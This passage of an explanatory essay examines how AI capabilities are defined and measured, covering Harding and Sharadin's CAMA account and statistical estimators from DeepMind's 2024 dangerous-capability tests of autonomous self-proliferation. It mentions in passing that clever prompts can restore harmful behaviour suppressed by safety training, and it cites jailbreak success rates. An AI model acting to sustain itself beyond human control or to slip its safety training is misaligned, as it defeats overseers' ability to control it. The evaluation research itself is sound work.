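Luck lowered the ratings for intentional action in all five experiments and for know-how in four. The exception was the first experiment with the clock, where the difference in know-how ratings was too small to rule out chance. Pavese and colleagues suggest that people took "Silvia knows how to send the signal at exactly 4pm" as a statement about what the spy can usually do, which one broken clock doesn't change. When the researchers asked about that Tuesday and that device, luck lowered the know-how ratings too. Know-how seems to have the same two readings as ability,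 one general and one tied to the occasion.

Pavese and colleagues conclude that acting intentionally depends partly on knowing the means to one's end. A statistical analysis gives them some support. Part of luck's effect on the intention ratings fits a sequence in which luck affected judgements of knowledge, which affected judgements of know-how, which affected judgements of intention. But participants gave all three ratings on one page, always in the same order, so the analysis can't establish which judgement led to which. Luck also had an effect on the intention ratings that the other two ratings did not account for.

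The lottery results do not fit easily with their explanation. In the lucky version, participants leaned towards agreeing that Alvin knew he would lose, with an average rating of 15.4, but leaned against agreeing that he knew how to lose. His success was almost certain, but he had no influence over the draw.

Quillien proposes that people call a result intentional when they see a strong causal link between the person's desire for it and the result. This explanation doesn't rely on knowledge. The link is weak if the person could easily have wanted the same thing, tried, and failed. This fits an experiment by Ericson and colleagues, in which a child wants a pink gumball and gets one from a machine that dispenses them at random. People were more willing to say that the child got it intentionally when the machine gave better odds, even though working it took no more skill.

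### Control instead of knowledge

Before Pavese and colleagues published their experiments, the philosophers Shepherd and Carter had argued in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* (2022) that control is what excludes luck from intentional action. Their main example is the baseball player Albert Pujols. In 2003 he got a hit in about 36% of his official at-bats, when the average player managed about 26%. His swing came from talent and years of practice, so it seems right to say that he got many of those hits intentionally. But as he swung, he didn't know that he was getting a hit, because he could easily have missed.

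If Shepherd and Carter are right, someone can fail most of the time and still succeed intentionally. They don't extend this to every rare success. They hesitate to say that even the greatest golfer makes a hole in one intentionally, since a professional's odds are about 3,000 to 1. They also don't offer a single success rate that separates intentional successes from other successes. They suggest that a person who falls off her bicycle four times in ten can't ride a bicycle, although a good batter fails more often than that.

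Pujols is not a clear counterexample to the hypothesis of Pavese and colleagues, which concerns knowledge of the means. He doesn't know that this swing will produce a hit, but he knows a great deal about how to hit a baseball. Carter and Shepherd go further in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control* (2023), where they argue that control requires neither knowledge of facts nor know-how.

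Carter and Shepherd take one of their examples, a trainee pilot called Simone, from Ernest Sosa. Trainees fall asleep and wake up strapped into a cockpit, unable to tell whether it is real or a simulator. Simone happens to be in a real plane, and she shoots accurately at real targets. She doesn't know she is hitting anything, because she could so easily have been in the simulator, but she has far more control over her shots than a novice would. Carter and Shepherd leave open whether she hits the real targets intentionally. Simone has presumably learned how to shoot, so the example shows at most that control doesn't require knowing what one is doing.

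### Harm without know-how

Someone worried about harm often needs to know only whether success is repeatable. Suppose Irina's abnormality made her open safes instead of landing jumps. A bank would have as much to fear from her as from a trained safe-cracker, as long as she kept trying and the safes stayed the same. Likewise, if Simone's targets were occupied buildings, the damage would not depend on whether she knew they were real.

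The man who guessed the reactor's password had no such ability to repeat his success. But a program with unlimited attempts would be certain to find the password by trying all ten billion combinations. Its success wouldn't be a fluke, even though it would need no insight into the password.

Know-how matters more when circumstances change. In an example of Katherine Hawley's that Pavese and colleagues retell, Susie believes that her smoking annoys Joe, but he is actually annoyed by the way she taps on her cigarette box whenever she smokes. She succeeds every time, but if she started keeping her cigarettes in a soft pouch, she might fail without knowing why. Irina's success could be just as fragile. In the story, she is guaranteed to land a salchow only when she attempts the wrong jump, so a coach who corrected her might make her fail. Similarly, a model might succeed in a thousand runs because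 of some feature of the test environment and then fail in a real network that lacks it. Changing the environment might reveal the problem, but more runs in the same environment would not.

Know-how also matters when people would do the harm with a model's help. A beginner who asked Irina for instructions would learn the wrong jump, while Pat, who can't do the stunts at all, has trained people who can. A model that can't carry out a procedure may still be dangerous because it can teach it to someone, and a model that carries one out reliably may explain it badly. So testing whether a model can complete an attack by itself doesn't show how much it would help a person carry one out.

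## A machine that outputs random text: defining a model's capability without assuming intention

The surfer, the darts players and Irina were all trying to do something, and the philosophers' accounts of ability depend on that. The conditional analysis concerns what a person would do if she tried, and Jaster counts the situations in which a person intends to act. It is much less clear whether a language model tries or intends to do anything. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) notes that many people talk about these models as if they had inner lives. Philosophers disagree about whether people are right to do so, and those who test models for dangerous capabilities have to work without waiting for the dispute to be settled.

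In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin define capability without assuming that models have intentions. Such a definition has to exclude cases like UNIFORM, their imaginary model that ignores its input and picks every token at random from its vocabulary, with all tokens equally likely. UNIFORM could therefore produce any text, including a correct proof, a sonnet or instructions for making a nerve agent.

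It almost certainly never will. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and we want one particular answer of 100 tokens, the chance of getting it in a single run is:

(1/50,000)^100 ≈ 10^(−470)

A computer that had run UNIFORM a billion times a second since the Big Bang would still have less than a 1 in 10^443 chance of having produced the answer. Even if 10^100 different wordings of the answer were acceptable, the chance per run would be only about 10^(−370).

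UNIFORM is more likely to produce a particular short answer than a particular long one. If "57" is a single token, each run has a 1 in 50,000 chance of beginning with it, and the chance of this happening at least once in 50,000 runs is about 63%. If it happens just after someone asks for the sum of 23 and 34, then according to the principle that Boylan calls Success, UNIFORM was able to give the right answer on that occasion. Harding and Sharadin accept that this is true in one sense of "can", but they don't think that sense matters in testing. Evaluators want to know what a model can do in general, and in that sense UNIFORM can do very little.

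### What counts as the model

Evaluators also have to specify what has the capability. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture, which together compute a score for each possible next token. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt's wording, the temperature, and the software that divides text into tokens. They regard this as a convention and suggest that anything evaluators hold fixed in every test can reasonably count as part of the model. Carro and colleagues later adopted the same division in their framework for describing evaluations.

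Where testers draw the boundary of the system affects what they should say about a hazard. Suppose a company puts a filter between a model and its users that blocks every harmful output. On Harding and Sharadin's view, the model keeps its general capability, though the model and filter together lack it. Someone worried about thieves copying the weights needs to know what the model can do alone, since the thieves wouldn't copy the filter.

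To test a capability, evaluators need a set of queries and a success condition. If the capability is adding two-digit numbers, each query is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if its output is their sum. The same query can be written as different inputs, such as "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?"

### Kevin and the Ming vases

Harding and Sharadin set out three requirements for a definition of capability, using the example of Kevin, who may be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The crudest test would be to hand him one vase and conclude that he has the ability if he judges it correctly and lacks it if he doesn't.

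Kevin may have guessed, so they require a definition to account for *reliability*, because the more reliably someone succeeds, the stronger the evidence of ability. If half the vases are forgeries, a person who judges by tossing a coin will be right about one vase half the time, but will be right about twenty in a row only about once in a million tries.

Kevin could also fail for reasons unrelated to his knowledge of vases, such as being distracted or being in a dark room. A definition therefore has to separate *competence*, the underlying capacity, from *performance*, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who understands that other people can have false beliefs but fails a test of this because she doesn't follow the wording of the question. Similarly, a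 language model may be unable to answer in the required format and still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

Suppose Kevin is right about nearly every vase, in good light and bad. He may still be unable to detect forgeries. He may have seen all these vases before and memorised which are genuine, or he may be sorting them by wear, and the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. He may even be guessing, though each success makes this less believable. Harding and Sharadin's remaining requirement, *non-coincidence*, is that a definition should explain why accidental successes are not evidence of ability and give evaluators a way to identify them.

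They add that the shortcut and the real ability must give different results in some possible case. Kevin's memorisation counts as a coincidence only because there are vases he hasn't memorised. If he had memorised every Ming vase in existence, or if wear were a perfect guide for all vases, we could fairly say that he can detect forgeries.

Harding and Sharadin think most people who work on machine learning assume a simpler definition, on which a model can do something if it does so reliably under some background conditions. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is at least compatible with this one. It describes capabilities as the tasks or functions a system can perform and how competently it performs them, and does not mention coincidence. The simpler definition meets the first two requirements but not the third, because a model can succeed reliably through memorisation.

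Shortcuts and memorisation have made some real test results hard to interpret. In a 2019 study that Harding and Sharadin describe, McCoy and colleagues examined BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one statement follows from another. They found that much of its success came from simple shortcuts, such as tending to say that a conclusion followed if it shared enough words with the premises. This shortcut would lead a model to accept that "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the judge". When the researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT did much worse. In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a well-known data set used to test whether models can tell causes from effects.

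### "Directed at" instead of "intends"

Harding and Sharadin call their own definition the conditional analysis of model abilities, or CAMA. With the notation slightly simplified, it is:

A model M is able to φ if and only if, in some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across queries: if M's output "is best explained by its being directed at" φing, then M succeeds in φing.

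The clause about explanation replaces "if S tried to φ" in the conditional analysis for people. Harding and Sharadin say that a model "tries" to φ when its output meets this condition, and add that their account doesn't depend on whether it is really trying. "Tries" in this sense doesn't imply a will, a belief or a desire.

We already explain some behaviour by its purpose without assuming a mind behind it. A thermostat switches on the heating in order to keep a room at 20 degrees. We can test this explanation by opening a window to see whether the heating comes on sooner, and the result doesn't depend on whether the thermostat wants anything. Philosophers disagree about whether explanations by purpose can always be reduced to ordinary causes or mental states. Harding and Sharadin argue that evaluators can assess such an explanation anyway, by checking whether its predictions hold when circumstances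 change.

The word "best" makes this a comparison. An output counts as an attempt at addition if addition explains it better than alternatives such as multiplying, repeating a number from the prompt, or producing text at random. The output doesn't have to be correct. A model that adds each column of digits properly but never carries will output 52 for 27 + 35, which counts as a failed attempt at addition. If evaluators couldn't recognise failed attempts, CAMA would amount to the claim that a model succeeds when it succeeds.

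### Adding 23 and 34

Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for whether an output is directed at φing. An output passes if it changes when evaluators change something relevant to φing, and stays the same when they change something irrelevant. For addition, changing one of the numbers is relevant and rewording the question isn't.

They apply this to three prompts, all of which could lead a model to output 57. One simply asks for 23 + 34. Another tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, and the last tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60. These are the results we should expect:

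| Prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Replace "+" with "plus" | Directed at adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just the sum | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| "Output 57", then the sum | 57 | 57 | No, because it ignores a relevant change |
| "Output a random number", then the sum | Probably some other number | Probably some other number | No, because it varies after an irrelevant change |

Evaluators can test the rival explanation in the same way. If the model is only repeating the number it was told to output, changing that number to 61 should change the output to 61, and writing "say" instead of "output" should make no difference.

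A single rewording is not enough to rule out luck. If the model picks each whole number from 50 to 60 equally often, it has a 1 in 11 chance of repeating 57 after one rewording and a 1 in 1,331 chance of repeating it after each of three rewordings.

The two-part test also fails to rule out some rival explanations. A model that multiplies passes both parts of a test for addition, because its output changes from 782 to 816 when 23 becomes 24 and stays the same when only the wording changes. Changing the sum to 24 + 33 would show that the model isn't adding, since the total is still 57 but the product rises to 792. Harding and Sharadin do say that evaluators must look for changes on which rival explanations make different predictions. That instruction seems more important, and the two-part test is best read as a rough version of it.

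Extending the test to agents takes more work, and Harding and Sharadin leave open how best to test systems that contain language models. An agent taking a hundred steps will rarely produce the same text twice, so evaluators would have to compare the kind of action it took, not its exact output. But the underlying idea still applies. In the earlier example, GPT-4o made a server hang by flooding it with data instead of exploiting a particular flaw. If the testers had repaired the flaw and run the task again, an agent directed at exploiting it should have changed its approach or failed, while the flood would presumably have worked just as well.

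### Discarding what was not an attempt

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a protocol with five steps:

1. Decide how to test the capability, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each of them.
3. Run the model on every query.
4. Using a test chosen in advance, check whether each output was an attempt, and discard those that weren't.
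5. If the model reliably succeeded at the queries it attempted under at least one set of conditions, conclude that it has the capability. Otherwise, conclude that it doesn't.

Step 4 can raise or lower a model's score. Suppose testers ask a model for 200 phishing emails. It refuses 150 times and writes the other 50, of which 45 would fool people. Counting only the emails it attempted raises its score from 22.5% to 90%. Now suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 chemistry questions right, 60 of them by reciting answers it saw in training. Once the testers discard those 60, the model has 20 successes in the remaining 40 attempts, so its score falls from 80% to 50%.

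A standard rule of probability makes the effect of step 4 easier to see:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) + P(success without an attempt)

An ordinary test estimates P(success), the overall chance of success, which includes coincidental successes that happen without an attempt. CAMA defines capability as P(success | attempt), the chance of success given an attempt. P(attempt) is closer to what Romero-Alvarado and colleagues call a propensity.

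Harding and Sharadin use the distinction to explain how different ways of changing a model's behaviour work. Developers often train a model further on people's ratings of its answers, partly so that it will refuse harmful requests. This mainly lowers P(attempt). For most capabilities, it doesn't change the chance that an attempt succeeds, which would explain why a clever prompt or a little more training can easily bring the harmful behaviour back. Putting worked examples in a prompt raises P(attempt) by showing the model which task to do. Asking the model to reason step by step raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.

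The same distinction helps with prompts that contain the answer. Harding and Sharadin want evaluators to use whichever prompt brings out the best performance in each model, which could tempt someone to include the answer in the prompt. Step 4 removes outputs that only repeat the prompt, because they aren't attempts at the task. But if the prompt teaches the model a new method, step 4 keeps the outputs that apply it, because they count as attempts. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls this kind of help "assistance", meaning a change in the input that reduces the work a system needs to reach a target, and distinguishes it from what the system has stored.

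Safety training that worked perfectly would be a harder case for CAMA. If a model never attempted hate speech, whatever anyone did to it, we would want to say that the training had removed the capability. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Lehrer's example of the man with the red sweets raises the same problem. Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt the fix proposed by Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, which requires that some action available to the model would lead to success.

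The repair may work better for models than for people. Critics complained that nobody had explained what makes an action available to a person. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin can measure availability by the total probability of all the outputs that would count as the action. But they then have to say how probable an action must be to be available, since nearly every action has some probability above zero for UNIFORM.

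The protocol raises two further worries. One, which Harding and Sharadin mention, is that a high score means little if the model attempted only a narrow range of queries. The other is that step 4 may discard failures more often than successes. When a model doesn't know an answer, it may well give a different wrong answer each time the wording changes. The behavioural test would then class these outputs as non-attempts and discard them, although many look like ordinary failures by a model that lacks the capability. The remaining outputs will make the model look more capable than it is, though in a test for dangerous capabilities this at least errs on the side of caution.

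The negative conclusion in step 5 is also too strong, because testers can never try every set of background conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more modestly that when a statement about what a model can do omits how testers elicited its performance, it describes only one way of setting up the test.

### When the answer is dangerous

Harding and Sharadin write about capabilities in general, and most of their examples involve addition and vases. Requiring non-coincidence looks less reasonable when the success is harmful. Suppose a model recites, word for word, a toxin-making procedure from a document in its training data. This resembles Kevin recognising a vase he has memorised, so a tester might report that the model lacks the capability, even though a toxin made by following the recited procedure would be just as poisonous.

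The definition still works here if testers describe the capability carefully. If the capability is working out how to make toxins, recitation isn't an attempt at it, and testers will see this when they ask for an unfamiliar toxin. If the capability is supplying a correct procedure for this particular toxin, recitation passes the behavioural test, because the model gives the same procedure when someone rewords the request and something else when asked about a different substance.

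Harding and Sharadin themselves allow for this when they discuss abilities specific to one setting. Kevin could earn a living detecting forgeries for an auctioneer who sold only vases Kevin had seen before. Likewise, a model that reproduces its training data has the ability in a setting where nobody asks it anything new.

Whether memorisation matters therefore depends on the threat model. If the danger is that someone will follow a standard procedure, a memorised copy may be all they need. If the procedure usually goes wrong and the person needs help working out why, a model that can only recite it is much less useful to them. A test of published questions can't distinguish a model that can only recite the procedure from one that can also troubleshoot it, because both will answer correctly.

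In a footnote, Harding and Sharadin concede that for certain harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, evaluators may be concerned if there is any situation in which the model does it. They conclude that the threshold for reliability depends on the capability. "Any situation" has to mean any situation that could plausibly arise, because otherwise it would include the one in which UNIFORM happens to produce hate speech.

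The concession makes most sense for harms that an output causes by itself. An insult hurts the person who reads it, however the model came to produce it. A model that insults someone in one conversation out of ten million, and has a hundred million conversations a day, will insult about ten people every day. The important measure here is how often the output appears. Harding and Sharadin suggest in another footnote that evaluators measure and report a model's tendency to attempt a harmful act as well as its ability.

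Instructions for making a weapon are different, because someone must recognise them as correct and follow them. If UNIFORM ever produced such instructions, they would be buried in a vast amount of nonsense, and a reader who could pick them out would hardly need them.

### What behaviour can't settle

CAMA depends on the best explanation of an output, and Harding and Sharadin admit that behaviour alone will never fully determine that explanation. Two capabilities could lead to the same behaviour in every possible test. They give the example of understanding language and merely being sensitive to which words tend to occur together. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the half of the test that needs irrelevant changes can't be run. No one knows how much a question must change before a memorised answer no longer helps.

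They therefore expect that evaluators will sometimes have to look inside the model and alter its internal representations to see what its output depends on. This is hard for outsiders to do with a commercial model because the company keeps the weights and training data private.

Some scientists are more sceptical of behavioural evidence. According to Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, they worry that people see minds everywhere, and recommend a rule that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive capability unless the system also has some theoretical feature that justifies the inference. Rushing restates the rule in terms of probability. If C is the capability, B the behaviour and T the theoretical feature, it amounts to:

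P(C | B, not-T) = P(C | not-T)

In other words, observing the behaviour should not change our estimate when the feature is missing. This may be sensible advice about whether a model has a concept of deception, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether a model can break into computer networks. If a model had broken into a hundred networks, that would be excellent evidence that it can, regardless of any theory about its internal design.

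The sceptics may partly be talking about a different kind of capability from Harding and Sharadin. When the danger comes from what a system does, two explanations that predict the same behaviour in every realistic setting also predict the same harm, so testers don't need to choose between them. The uncertainty matters when the explanations agree on every test so far but would disagree elsewhere. For example, a model that recognises old software flaws and a model that finds new ones could get the same score on a test that contains only old flaws.

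### Measuring a capability that might be a guess

The main rivals to CAMA from 2025 and 2026 come from people with a problem of measurement to solve.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that every test score already presupposes some theory of capability, usually one that the testers never state. The usual theory is that a capability is the average score plus or minus random error. They set out several alternatives from educational testing, including one with an explicit place for lucky successes. It treats a capability as a set of skills:

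P(correct answer) = 1 − s, if the model has every skill the question requires
P(correct answer) = g, if it doesn't

Here s is the chance of a slip, and g is the chance of getting the answer right anyway, by guessing or taking a shortcut. CAMA requires evaluators to sort individual outputs into attempts and coincidences. With this model, they can instead estimate how often coincidences occur and adjust for them.

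Suppose one model in ten has some hazardous skill. A model with the skill answers a question wrongly 10% of the time (s), and a model without it answers correctly 25% of the time (g). After one correct answer, the chance that a model has the skill rises from 10% to about 29%. After three, it is about 84%. But the 84% figure assumes that a model without the skill would have to get lucky three separate times. If a single shortcut works on all three questions, and one unskilled model in four has found it, the chance after three correct answers is only about 24%, no higher than after one.

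Guesses and shortcuts therefore need different remedies, although g covers both. Asking more questions of the same kind will expose someone who guesses, but it won't expose Kevin if he sorts vases by wear and all the forgeries in the shop are worn. Jo and Wilson warn that theories of human testing treat errors as random and independent, and that AI systems systematically violate this assumption.

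Jo and Wilson also vary the wording of questions, but for a different purpose from Harding and Sharadin's. Each question in a standard test has just one wording, which may suit one model and not another. Jo and Wilson tested seven openly available models on eight tasks, using many versions of each question, and accounted for the variation when estimating capability. If a model answers a question correctly in six wordings out of ten, averaging over the wordings gives it a score of 60% on that question. Harding and Sharadin would probably class the model's answers as non-attempts and leave the question out.

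Different theories gave different results in Jo and Wilson's tests. One model was equally accurate on two tasks, but they estimated its ability to be higher on the task with harder questions. They say no theory is strictly better than the others, and ask evaluators to state which one they are using and what a higher score is supposed to mean.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues define a capability as a hidden property of a system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. The definition doesn't mention coincidence, but it gives testers a way to detect it, because success should become rarer as tasks get harder. If a model solves some very hard problems but fails at easier ones that require the same skill, the hidden property doesn't explain that pattern, which may instead come from memorisation.

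### How reliable is "reliably"?

Under CAMA, a capable model succeeds reliably when it tries, but there is no fixed minimum success rate. Harding and Sharadin leave the rate open because they think it should vary with the capability. Researchers who need a number have chosen very different ones.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), a study of how training changes a model's reasoning, distinguishes accuracy from capability. Accuracy is the chance that a model answers a question correctly in one attempt, while capability is whether it can generate a correct answer at all. That definition would make UNIFORM, which outputs random text, capable of answering every question. The study therefore counts a question as within a model's capability only if the model's chance of solving it exceeds a small threshold, typically between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

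*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds for a model's probability of solving a task. Below a tiny probability ε, success is practically impossible. Above a higher probability δ, which is meant to exclude "lucky guesses", the model can solve the task reliably. Tasks between the two thresholds are at the frontier of what the model is learning.

Suppose a model solves a hacking task in one run out of 200. By the first study's standard, it has the capability if the threshold is 1 in 1,000 but not if it is 1 in 100. By the second's, it almost certainly lacks reliable capability, though the task isn't impossible for it. *From Grind to Grasp* defines a capability as the targets a system can reach within a given budget of work. On that definition, the task is probably out of reach with a budget of one run, but a budget of 1,000 runs gives a better than 99% chance of at least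 one success.

No threshold of this kind can rule out coincidence by itself. A program that picks answers at random on a four-option exam is right 25% of the time, far above a threshold of 1%, so it would count as capable of answering every question. A model that has memorised the exam would pass even if the threshold δ were 99%.

Other definitions are based on a pattern across many results. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as stable performance on a group of similar test items, so no single result establishes or refutes it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates capability from reliability by having models attempt each task several times. It gives the example of an invented model that attempts ten tasks four times each and succeeds in 60% of its attempts. If the model solves six tasks every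 time and never solves the other four, it is reliable but can do only six tasks. It could also reach 60% by solving nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four, in which case it can do nine tasks but none reliably.

Under this last way of counting, one success in four attempts is enough to show that a model can do a task. This rule is reasonable for comparing office assistants, where a lucky result on one task makes little difference to the total. It is riskier when one success on one task could trigger a developer's strictest safeguards, and it does not help when the true success rate is so low that even four hundred attempts would usually produce no successes.

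## Google DeepMind's 2024 agent tests: estimating successes too rare to observe

In 2024 Google DeepMind tested whether its Gemini 1.0 models, working as agents, could do the tasks an AI system would need to keep itself running without human help, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues describe the tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. One task, "Implement paper", had four stages. Two models tried each stage ten times without guidance, and every attempt failed.

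A model that could never pass any stage would fail all forty attempts, but a model with a 1% chance of passing each stage would also fail all forty about two times in three. The second model could still be dangerous, because it would need only about 400 attempts on average to finish the task if it kept its progress after each stage. Phuong and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the probability of success even when they had not observed any.

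### No successes, or only one

Suppose a model has the same probability p of succeeding in every run, and no run affects another. All k runs then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attempt with a 1% chance of success. Over 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60%. The chance that all k runs succeed, called pass^k, is p^k, where p is the chance of success on each run. For the same model, that is only 0.01% over two runs. Such a model would be useless to someone who needs it to work every time, but might be good enough for someone who needs only one success, depending on what each attempt costs. These calculations don't hold if the agent learns from its failures or the target's defenders notice the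 first attack and respond.

Testers don't know p and have to infer it from results. If n runs all fail, they can ask how high p could be before such a result became surprising. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

If an agent fails every run, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 26% after ten runs, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a success.

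One success in 100 runs suggests a success rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.025% to 5.4%, so the highest plausible rate is more than 200 times the lowest. A model with the lowest rate would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 runs, and a model with the highest rate would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at most once.

This uncertainty carries over to pass@k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, describe the usual estimator, for a model that succeeded in s of b runs:

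estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k)

C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from b, so the estimate is the share of those choices that include at least one success. It is correct on average, but after one success in 100 runs it puts pass@50 at 50% and pass@100 at 100%. If the true success rate per run, p, were 0.1%, pass@100 would be about 10%. The estimator is undefined when k is larger than the number of runs.

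### DeepMind's four estimators

Phuong and colleagues used four methods, moving to the next only when the one before gave no estimate.

Google DeepMind's first method, which it called the end-to-end method, was to run the whole task repeatedly and count successes. A model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p runs on average to succeed once, so this is impractical when each run takes hours and p is one in many thousands.

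If no run succeeded, they divided the task into milestones. They started the model at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, usually by giving it a human-written solution to them, and measured how often it reached the next. With two milestones, M₁ and M₂, the estimate is:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁)

Suppose the model has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each of a task's two milestones, and so a 1 in 400 chance of completing the task. In 100 complete runs, there is a 78% chance of no successes, and only about five runs will pass the first milestone and attempt the second. The testers could instead try the first milestone 100 times, then start the model 100 times with the first already complete. That takes about the same work, because each attempt covers only part of the task. They should see about five successes at each milestone, and multiplying the two success rates gives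 an estimate of about 1 in 400. The chance of an estimate of zero falls to about 1%. The estimate's variance, a measure of how much it would change if the testers repeated the experiment, is more than nine times smaller.

For milestones that the model never passed, Phuong and colleagues used a method called expert best-of-N. At each step the model produced N possible actions, which they ranked by the probability the model gave them. A human expert then chose the first one that seemed to make progress. Choosing the action ranked i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which divides the estimated chance of success by i(i + 1). The top-ranked action counts as one bit and halves the estimate. The second counts as about 2.6 bits and divides it by six, and the third counts as about 3.6 bits and divides it by twelve.

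As a last resort, the Google DeepMind researchers took a solution written by a person and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that text, given what it had seen at each point. This is a lower bound on the model's chance of success because it ignores every other way of solving the task, and it can be far too low. If a model gives each of the 1,000 tokens in the human solution a probability of 90%, the estimate is 0.9^1000, or about 10^(−46), even though the model strongly favors the human's choice at every token.

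### Ten tasks with known answers

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the second and third methods on tasks that models could solve, to compare the estimates with real success rates. They did the work in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They used ten harmless programming, logic and arithmetic tasks, testing GPT-4o on most of them and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo on the rest. For each task they made 100 complete runs and 100 attempts at each milestone.

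When they counted a run as successful only if the model submitted the right answer at every milestone in the right order, the milestone method did well. The real rate fell outside its 97.5% confidence interval on just one task. When they counted any run that ended with the right final answer, the real rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and in each of the seven the method had underestimated it. Their results for five of the tasks were:

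| Task | Real rate, final answer only | Real rate, every milestone in order | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program, run it and edit it again | 3% | 1% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% |
| Write a series of number-sequence scripts | 76% | 72% | 67% (75.3%) | 14% |
| Follow puzzles through a set of folders | 79% | 46% | 39% (48%) | 0.4% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 91% | 58% | 56% (65%) | 0.2% |
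| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 96% | 95% (97%) | 0.4% |

Some of the seven misses were narrow. On the number-sequence task, the real rate was 76% and the upper limit was 75.3%, a difference too small to detect with 100 runs. The gaps for the folder puzzles and the freon problem were much too large to be due to chance.

The milestone method underestimated success because it counted only one path to the answer. In one task, a step had twelve possible answers, so a model that had failed the earlier steps could still get past it one time in twelve by guessing. In another, the researchers expected the model to use kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour. Some milestones can also be done in any order. One of DeepMind's tasks required the agent to sign up for an online service before installing some software, though it could have installed the software first.

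The estimates also depended heavily on the solution from which the model started each milestone. On the program-editing task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. Starting the second milestone from those solutions gave an estimated overall success rate of 0.1%. When the researchers used a good human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. Neither estimate matched the 1% of full runs in which the model completed every milestone.

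Expert best-of-N did worse, giving estimates that were far too low and had little relation to the real rates. Højmark and colleagues point out that the method at least halves the estimate at every step, even when nearly any action would work. Ten easy steps would reduce the estimate for a perfectly reliable model to 1 in 1,024. They also argue that no formula could convert bits of help into success rates. If testers keep adding trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task, its bit count will eventually match that of a hard task, even though the model still succeeds at the easy task far more often.

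They proposed that the expert should instead count how many of the N actions make progress. Eight useful actions out of ten, for example, would multiply the estimate by 0.8. This method gave estimates much closer to the real rates on most of the ten tasks. It assumes that a run never recovers from a bad step, which becomes less plausible as models get better at correcting their mistakes.

Only one of the ten tasks had a success rate below 20%, so the experiment gives little evidence of how large these errors would be for a success rate of 1 in 10,000. But an underestimate is the more dangerous error here, and the causes the researchers found would also affect estimates of rarer successes.

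### What forty failures rule out

For "Implement paper", Phuong and colleagues used the milestone method with a Bayesian calculation that initially treated all success rates as equally likely. After ten failures at each of the four milestones, the calculation gave a 97.5% probability that the chance of completing the task in one run was below 1 in 2,700. This estimate does not cover repeated attempts.

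Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed the same forty failures with repeated attempts in mind. They found that the answer depends mainly on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Let p be the chance of passing each of k milestones, and B the total number of attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone. When success is rare, the chance of completing the task is roughly:

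- B × p^k, if every failure sends the agent back to the start
- (B × p)^k / k!, if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed

With four milestones, 100 attempts and p = 0.1%, the first probability is about 1 in 10 billion and the second is about 4 in a million.

They then asked how many attempts someone could make before the chance of at least one success might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, forty observed failures support a limit of 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support a limit of only ten. An agent that can save its work after every stage may therefore be much more dangerous than one that can't, even if their test records are identical.

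These limits depend on assumptions that the tests can't check. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the agent does no better in real use than from the prepared starting points, and that it can't skip milestones or find another route. Højmark and colleagues' results give reason to doubt both assumptions. Multiplying the milestones' success rates also gives the wrong estimate if successes at different milestones share a cause. Suppose the model in the earlier example chooses a certain piece of software 1 time in 20, and passes both milestones when it does and neither when it doesn't. Tests of each milestone would again show a success rate of 1 in 20, but the chance of completing the task would also be 1 in 20, not 1 in 400.

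### Tasks of unequal difficulty

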